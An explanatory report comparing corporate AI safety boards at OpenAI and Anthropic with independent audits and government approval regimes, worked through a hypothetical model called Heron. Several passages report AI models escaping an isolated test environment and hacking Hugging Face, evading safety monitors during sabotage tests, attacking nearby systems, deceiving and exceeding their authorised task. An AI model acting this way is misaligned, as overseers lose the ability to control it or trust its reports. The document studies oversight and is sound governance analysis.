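# Corporate AI safety boards compared with independent audit and government approval

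## What a safety board, an audit and a government approval each do

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build such models, and their managers largely decide for themselves when to release them to the public. A model that can write software or plan a laboratory experiment may also help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, so several companies have given the job of overseeing safety to a safety board, which is a committee, council or trust inside the company's own structure. A board's outside members are those who neither work for the company nor manage it.

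Outside auditors examine a company's accounts, and makers of aircraft and medicines need government approval before they can sell their products. Whether a safety board could serve the same purpose as either check depends on what each reviewer can see and what it can stop.

### How a company decides to release a model

A release decision is the decision to make a model available to users outside the company. Staff first test whether the model can do certain dangerous things, then compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published set of rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with such a framework. One threshold in Anthropic's framework was the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make and use chemical,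 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework had two tiers. A model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability needed them during development, whether or not the company planned to release it. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release.

Someone then has to read the results and decide what to do. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. They can also decide without the group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies against practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Ten scored at least 50% for setting out how a decision to proceed is made, but nine scored 10% or less for oversight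 by a risk committee of the board of directors. In most cases, the chief executive kept considerable discretion. The scores measure what companies have put in writing, and practice may be better or worse. Companies can also change what they have written. The third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitments to pause unilaterally, with a long public explanation.

### One release and three reviewers

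In an independent audit, an outside organisation examines a company's models, controls or safety claims against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors need deep access to non-public information, which distinguishes an audit from tests that any paying customer could run. Under an approval regime, a company cannot legally sell or operate a product until a public authority agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a version for frontier AI in which the authority bases its decision on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety.

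A hypothetical case shows how far an audit and a government approval differ from a safety board. A company has trained a model, Heron, and wants to release it on 1 June. In the company's tests, Heron gave real help with several steps of growing a dangerous virus, enough to cross a threshold in the company's safety framework. Engineers built a filter to block such requests, and it stopped 990 of the 1,000 harmful prompts that staff tried.

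The safety board receives a forty-page summary a week before it meets. Its members can question the head of safety, ask why every test prompt was in English, and send the team back to do more tests. Then they judge whether the release fits the company's framework and, if their remit is wide enough, whether the release is wise. They answer for that judgement to whoever appointed them, usually the company's directors. They can't easily discover that the figure of 990 is wrong, so if the tests were poor, they will probably repeat the mistake.

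Auditors would start with that figure. They would get access to the filter, test scripts and logs, interview the engineers, and run their own attacks. Suppose they reword requests over several days and get past the filter in 80 of 1,000 attempts, when the standard allows 20. They would report that the company's claim fails. The directors would still decide whether to delay Heron, repair the filter or go ahead on 1 June. The auditors are responsible only for the accuracy of their opinion and for following the standard. If the standard were weak, they could in good faith give a dangerous model a clean report.

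Under an approval regime, the company applies to an agency, and Heron stays off the market until officials agree that it meets the legal requirement. Officials can demand more evidence, and they answer to courts, legislators and the public whether they approve or refuse. Much of the evidence may still come from the company. In the scheme that *Certified Safe* sets out, the regulator lists the requirements and the applicant plans the experiments to meet each one. But the agency, rather than the company, decides what counts as safe enough and whether the company has shown it.

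Nothing prevents a company or a government from combining these. A safety board can commission an audit, and an agency can insist on one.

### Advice, veto and prior approval

"Oversight" covers powers of very different strength. An advisory board gives an opinion that management may ignore. A board with a veto can stop a release, but only if it acts in time. If the summary of Heron's tests reaches the board on 3 June, the model is already out, and if the members cannot agree on a veto, the release goes ahead. When a reviewer must approve the release first, Heron stays unreleased after a late summary or a deadlocked vote.

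The difference also determines who has to make the case. Board members with a veto must find a reason to stop, often from papers management prepared, whereas under prior approval the company must give a reason to go ahead. As OpenAI's framework describes it, the company's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors that can review release decisions, fits the veto model, because the board "may reverse a decision" of management. A deadline can make prior approval work more like a veto. The US drug law of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse a drug.

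A company could adopt a rule requiring its safety board's consent before it releases any model. That would be a strong arrangement but not an approval regime, because the company could change the rule. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. A separate body can bind the company by contract, but the worst legal consequence of defying it is liability for breach. The only board they found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts and has no say over the release of AI models.

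### Five questions for every reviewer

A title such as "safety committee" or "independent assessor" reveals little about what its holder can do. Five questions reveal more, and they apply equally to a company trust, an audit firm and an aviation regulator.

1. Who appoints and pays the reviewers? Schuett and colleagues argue that a board is more independent if it chooses its own later members, since a company that keeps the choice can steer the board over time. Auditors have a similar difficulty when the company under examination pays the bill.

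2. What can they see? A board of employees learns things easily, through colleagues and corridor talk, but its members have little protection if they press an unwelcome point. Outsiders are freer to object and slower to find out what is going on. Time matters as well as access, because somebody who gives a company two days a year cannot check much.

3. What can they stop? The answer may be a release, a training run, the use of a model by the company's own staff, or nothing at all.

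4. What happens if the company ignores them? For an advisory board the remedies are informal: members can publish their view or resign, and employees may threaten to leave. A contract adds damages. Under an approval regime the sale itself is unlawful.

5. Who learns what they found? A damning report that only the chief executive reads leaves everyone else where they were. Stelling and colleagues found that not one of the twelve companies had committed itself to letting outside evaluators report without interference. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to directors and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a shortened version for the public.

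How much reviewers can achieve depends on the combination of their powers, their access to information and who receives their findings. People with a veto can do little with it if they see only a summary, and even reviewers with excellent access have little effect if only the managers whose work they criticise receive the findings.

### Two ways to be wrong

Every reviewer can make two mistakes: letting a dangerous product through, and holding back a safe one.

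In a notorious case from 1937, an in-house reviewer cleared a dangerous product. The control laboratory of S.E. Massengill, an American drug maker, checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, but nobody tested it for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and *Certified Safe* recounts that more than 100 people died before officials had recovered the remaining stock.

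Holding back a safe product also does harm, though this is rarely reported. Patients go without a treatment, or a flaw in widely used software stays open because the model that would have found it is awaiting approval. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he also expects AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, focuses his argument on delay. He wrote, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), that an approval agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China.

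Officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one. When an approved product kills people, the victims can be identified and the approval traced to an official. The people harmed by a delay are scattered, and most never learn that it affected them. An official who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason to ask for one more study. The history of drug law is consistent with this account. Congress strengthened the FDA in 1938 after the Elixir deaths and again in 1962 after thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Both times legislators were responding to harm from a drug rather than harm from a delay, although two episodes cannot show how officials weigh their daily decisions.

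Inside a company, by contrast, the pressure tends to favor release. Managers see that a delay can reduce the next quarter's revenue and let a rival announce first, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on strangers. Outside members of a safety board are somewhere in between, because a disaster would damage their reputations but a delay hurts the people who appointed them. So an agency and a safety board could look at the same evidence about Heron and lean in opposite directions, even if both are honest.

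### Use inside the company before release

In practice, the company's engineers would probably have been using Heron since April, before the 1 June date, to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Using a model inside the company that built it, often before any release, is called internal deployment. Anthropic has said that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development." *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites this statement as an example of the little that companies make public about internal deployment.

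Internal use of an AI model poses some risks that public release does not. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A model used internally may also have permissions that no customer could grant it, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Outsiders are unlikely to notice problems, because there are no customers to report them and no independent researchers testing the model. The model also keeps changing, so an inspector lacks the fixed version that a release would provide.

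A late-May review of Heron would come about eight weeks after the company began to rely on it. If Heron tended to sabotage code, or if thieves had copied it from a poorly guarded server, the damage would be done before the safety board considered the release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they sell, according to her sources, and people at both companies have debated keeping future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A rule that applies only at release would never cover such a model.

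Review can start before a model is released. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment, and *Certified Safe* proposes that a company should need the regulator's authorisation before it trains a large model. The paper also lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, first among the difficulties of running such a regime, because an agency that controls sales has no natural way to see what engineers run on their own machines.

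Companies can also add a check when they start using a model internally. In November 2026, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait is voluntary and applies only to that kind of research.

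## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of a few of the company's directors, has written authority to stop a release. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of letting OpenAI reorganise its business. Over the following year, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI released the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity and cancelled that model's successor. OpenAI has said very little about what the committee did in any of these cases.

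### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and its nonprofit board still controlled the business when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and OpenAI reinstated him four days later. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

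One of those directors was Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In May 2026 he testified in a lawsuit between Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. Fortune reported that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Despite the memo, he later signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement because he was trying to save the company from destruction.

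The crisis was an imperfect test of a safety veto, because an independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. Holding back a model for a month also disrupts a company far less than losing its chief executive. But the directors had the legal authority to act and still lost within four days, because OpenAI could not run without its employees and investors. Any company board depends on its employees and investors in the same way, whereas an official who refuses a licence does not need the applicant's engineers to stay in their jobs.

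### From advice to a power of delay

Six months after Altman's return, a largely new board set up the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) announced in May that the committee included the board's chair, Bret Taylor, two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, so Altman and his senior staff were reviewing work they were responsible for. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

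As a result of the review, OpenAI made the committee an "independent Board oversight committee" in September 2024, without Altman and led by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names three other members: D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

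None of the four members managed the company, so they were outsiders in the sense that matters for a safety board. As directors of OpenAI, they also had the usual responsibility for its success.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose. California and Delaware had a say because state attorneys general supervise charities. The first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the final version, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. It also holds about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just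 cut a deal with California* (2025).

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, describes the committee's powers. The committee belongs to the foundation rather than the commercial company, and it oversees safety and security practices in how models are developed and deployed. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even if a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

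That last provision matters because OpenAI writes the thresholds. It lets the committee's members decide that a threshold is wrong. If they could only check compliance, they would have to pass any model that met the threshold, however badly drawn it was.

On safety and security issues, committee members and the commercial company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. This rule is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law, under which directors balance the public purpose against profit.

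The memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. It isn't clear whether this means prior approval or only a veto. Under a veto, a model like the imaginary Heron would be released if the committee had not finished its review by the release date. The memorandum describes the right as consistent with earlier practice, which suggests the veto in OpenAI's framework. Kolter similarly told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

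The agreement makes the committee harder to weaken than a body that exists only under a company's own rules. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum alone, and California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Under the agreement, the foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need the attorney general's consent. California officials also meet regularly with senior people from the foundation and the company.

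The attorneys general supervise OpenAI as an organisation with charitable duties, but neither has to examine a model or approve its release. If the committee cleared a dangerous model after an honest review, the two states would have no obvious ground under the agreements to stop its release.

### A release, step by step

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. Company leaders tell the Safety and Security Committee about the tests. Its members can accept the decision, ask for more evidence, require further safeguards or halt the release.

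In Heron's case, the advisory group might recommend release with the filter in place, and Altman might agree. At the briefing, Kolter might then ask for tests in languages other than English. If those tests take three weeks, the release is delayed by that long, even though nobody has vetoed it.

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in the Musk lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for information before the final review had caused delays many other times. He said the company had not pushed back.

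Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers and policy staff from two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony in a review of how OpenAI has kept its promises. Because Kolter was testifying in court, his account is good evidence that the committee has used its powers, but he did not identify the models or explain the reasons for the delays. The two formal delays could have prevented serious harm, or they could have lasted a few days while staff finished minor paperwork.

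The committee's members serve part time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the commercial company. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the commercial company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." If the committee has no staff of its own, its members learn nearly everything they know about a model from employees of the company they oversee.

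Under OpenAI's memorandum, the commercial company must supply the foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could also spend its own money. So if the committee lacks analysts, the most likely reason is that the foundation's directors have not insisted on having them.

The committee also depends on how the company organises its safety work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (both accounts are in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper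 was right, the committee has lost the one team that could give it an overall picture of a model's risks.

### Members who sit on both boards

At the time of the agreements, Kolter was the only committee member who did not also sit on the commercial company's board. He can attend its meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sat on both the foundation's board and the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He may observe the commercial board but has no vote there. Unless someone has left, three of the five committee members still sit on both boards.

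A director who sits on both boards might approve, at one meeting, a revenue forecast that assumes an October launch, and at another have to judge whether the October model is safe while disregarding the forecast. The law can require directors to keep the two decisions separate, but a judge would find it hard to tell whether they had. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI's remedy is annual training on the directors' separate duties, given by the commercial company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

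Someone has to decide that a question concerns safety before a director can apply the mission-only rule. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it makes that decision. If engineers propose a cheaper design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, managers could treat the choice as a product decision rather than a safety decision, and the committee might never hear about it.

The overlap also weakens enforcement. If the commercial company ignored the committee, the foundation could remove the company's directors or bring a claim under the contract. A majority of the foundation's board would presumably have to agree, but most of its members are also directors of the commercial company, so they would be voting to remove themselves or sue a company they direct. Two directors whom OpenAI added to both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large OpenAI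 customers, which gives them another reason to avoid a dispute.

The overlap has some advantages. Directors of the commercial company hear about plans early, know which managers to question and can raise a safety problem before the company has promised customers a launch date. As observers, Kolter and Christiano get much of this information without a vote on commercial matters, which looks like a better arrangement than their colleagues have. The Delaware agreement called for two directors with seats only on the foundation's board within a year, and Christiano's arrival appears to have met that condition some weeks before the deadline.

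### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated computer environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI never named and has since deactivated, as Fortune reported.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on these tests. According to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on company documents and news reports, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had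 made the attack public.

All of this happened during internal testing, before any release decision, so the power to halt releases would not have helped. The committee's authority over development practices was broad enough to cover internal testing, and members could have asked how OpenAI isolated its most capable models and whether monitoring covered every test. Nobody outside the company knows what role the committee played before the harm occurred, including whether members asked these questions or were told about earlier escapes. OpenAI has since given the committee a clear role, saying that it will oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

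In response, the company stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August. It also extended monitoring to all tests in which its stronger models use tools, which it estimated would take about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these measures in detail but does not mention the committee. The directors may have demanded the pause, approved it or only heard about it from management.

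### Astra and its cancelled successor

On 7 August, while that work was under way, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model called Astra. By 1 September it was convinced that Astra had them, and Astra became the first model it rated Critical. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

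OpenAI's framework did not specify which safeguards a Critical model needed. The company had planned to add them before any model became so capable, but Not For Private Gain points out that Astra arrived first. OpenAI therefore had to design the safeguards while deciding what counted as adequate, and the committee had no settled standard to hold it to. A power to go beyond the company's thresholds would be most useful in a case like this.

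OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests using jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave the models a chance to attack nearby security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI added monitoring that could interrupt suspicious activity and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

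These are large improvements, but an attacker who can keep trying may exploit the remaining 8.5%, which is why the additional layers matter. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors.

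The committee exists to consider questions such as whether Astra should be released given those risks. OpenAI stated that the safeguards were sufficient under its framework, but did not say in either of its September posts whether the committee had reviewed the evidence, approved the release or asked for changes. The members may well have spent weeks on the question, but outsiders cannot check.

On 28 September, by contrast, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its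 authorised task and one on accurately reporting what it had done.

The public explanation came from Jain, a manager, not the committee. Under OpenAI's procedure, the decision would have belonged to Altman or his delegate. If management acted alone, the case is evidence that a company can hold back a valuable product without an order from its board, despite commercial pressure to release it. The cancellation would then be weak evidence of how well the committee works. Managers may also have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to object, in which case the committee had an influence that outsiders could not see.

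### Christiano's test

Christiano joined six days after Astra's release, and he did not present his appointment as a vote of confidence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimates a 4% risk that rapid progress in AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over the next year, and a 15% risk over the next three. He calls these figures subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. His main worry is that AI systems could soon automate AI research and improve much faster than people can learn to control them. Companies also train their systems to earn as much reward as possible, which could teach the systems to seek power and hide their actions.

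Christiano thinks that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the committee because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk substantially if it "rises to the occasion," and because he could offer expertise at a critical time. A developer can slow down, share evidence about its safeguards and work towards common standards without waiting for others, though Christiano expects that governments will eventually have to coordinate too. He also writes that the other committee members take these issues seriously.

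Christiano advises everyone else to judge OpenAI and its competitors "by externally verifiable behavior and results." By that standard, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, since anyone can see that the model never came out. The delays that Kolter described are much weaker evidence, because no outsider can connect them to a model or a danger. Christiano's own appointment is hard to judge. OpenAI's foundation chose, without any obligation to do so, someone who says publicly that the company is not doing enough, but he has only one vote on the committee and its deliberations are confidential.

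OpenAI could make the committee's work easier to judge without revealing trade secrets. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to state when the committee had required safeguards or delayed a model, what staff the committee had, and how it had learned of safety incidents. Even a list of delayed models and the reasons for each delay would let researchers compare the committee's concerns with what happened after release.

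### Complaints from the safety staff

In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before sent a letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluation group METR when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Mikita Balesni had tested models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend.

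In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni respond to several accusations. They deny leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni reject the charge that they dealt with outside organisations beyond their mandates, and say that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She writes that she had asked the company to remove the access, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. The three also say that OpenAI never raised another allegation, about a board-level memo, with them.

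The letter presents OpenAI's case against the three only as accusations that they dispute, so a reader cannot judge from it whether the company had good grounds. Their broader complaint, which does not depend on those grounds, is that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. A committee without its own investigators needs employees who are willing to bring it bad news. If employees keep quiet, its members have only management's briefings.

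The letter ends by asking OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company and not to go ahead with developments that make its models still harder to monitor. It also asks OpenAI to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns, and to set clear rules for their work with outside organisations. The committee could probably use its oversight of safety practices to pursue all of these requests. Whether it could review the dismissals themselves depends on how OpenAI defines a safety matter. The published agreements do not oblige the committee's members to answer the letter.

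Constantin (2026) reported on 3 October, in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, that another member of the safety staff, David Robinson, had resigned. Robinson, who led the team's transparency work, argued in an essay for The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. That standard would be much stricter than anything in OpenAI's agreements with the two states. The owner of an American nuclear plant needs a licence from a federal regulator to start a reactor, and its own directors' approval is not enough.

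## Anthropic's trust, Google's advisory council and Axon's ethics board

OpenAI has given its committee written authority to halt a release. Other companies have given outsiders weaker or less direct powers. At Anthropic, a group of trustees chooses most of the directors. Google appointed an advisory council in 2019 and dissolved it before its first meeting. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, advised against a product in 2022. The company announced the product anyway, and most of the board resigned.

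### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Its trustees must hold Anthropic to its mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, rather than manage property for particular people, such as a family's children, as they would in an ordinary trust.

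When Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026, the trust had four members and a vacancy. Lichtenberg (2026) lists the members in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined five days before the filing.

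Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four made a career in AI safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). People who choose directors may not need to understand how a filter works, but they need to know when a director is being too easy on management. For that, they depend on somebody else's analysis of the models.

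Trustees serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. By Schuett and colleagues' proposed test, a body that picks its own members is harder for the company to influence, although Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

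Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, but they can go to work there. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, a ban on owning shares does little to address a trustee's interest in a future job, and a waiting period between the two roles would address it more directly.

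### Four directors out of seven

The trust owns a single Class T share, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly own another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Investors who bought shares in the listing divide the remaining 49.9%, and the founders own some of those shares too. The founders could keep Dario Amodei on the board by voting together, even if every outside investor voted to remove him.

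If no majority of the founders agrees, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders lose that share once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust would then have by far the most say in choosing the board.

The trustees were slow to use the power they already had. In early October, loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative held the other three seats. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei could break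 a three-to-three tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

For more than four months, the trust's directors could not outvote the rest of the board. The trustees could have fixed this with one appointment. The prospectus says that the trust's directors make up a majority of the board's "authorized members," a phrase that counts empty seats. Vacancies at an approval agency usually slow approvals, whereas this vacancy left more of the decision with the chief executive.

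Because the trust chooses most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

### Who could overrule the trust

The charter in force before the listing let the company convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trustees and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. But Anthropic had said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement, which should contain the details, was still unpublished in early October. loops asked Anthropic to publish it and a separate voting agreement that might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

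The listing also gave employees other than the founders shares that carry votes only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes these as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

OpenAI's directors lost to much the same alliance in November 2023, when employees sided with Sam Altman against the board that had dismissed him. At Anthropic, the alliance could push the trustees aside through a lawful procedure, without threatening to leave. The employees' vote also gives the trust some protection, because the founders would have to persuade their own staff first. The extent of that protection depends on whether staff would side with the trustees in a dispute about safety, and nobody has tested that.

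### Whether the trustees have a say in a release

Reports differ on how far the trust can intervene. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. The two accounts may describe the same power. The trustees receive advance notice of certain actions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares, and can then press their directors to stop those actions.

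Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required deferring to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's safety framework comes closer to such a requirement. Since February 2026, the company has published risk reports that estimate the overall risk from its models and their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that from other developers' models. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the trust must both approve it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

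Suppose Anthropic had built Heron, the imaginary model that gives real help with growing a dangerous virus. If managers argue that the filter makes Heron safe, the rule does not apply, and the trustees can only advise and use their influence over directors. If managers concede that the filter lets some of this help through but point out that three rival models give the same help, the trustees must agree before the company goes ahead. This gives the trustees a say when the temptation to go ahead is greatest, because any company in a race can argue that its rivals already do the same. But managers draft the reasoning first, and they have some freedom to present the safeguards as adequate.

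Outside that rule, the trustees would have to work through the board. They could ask their four directors to delay Heron and, if the directors refused, remove them, find and brief replacements, and wait for a vote. That might take months, and Heron is due out on 1 June. The threat of removal may have more effect than removal itself, since directors know the trustees can replace them. The trust also chose both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, who are the directors closest to a release decision. Unlike OpenAI's committee, theirs isn't backed by an agreement with a state attorney general.

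### The February change to the safety framework

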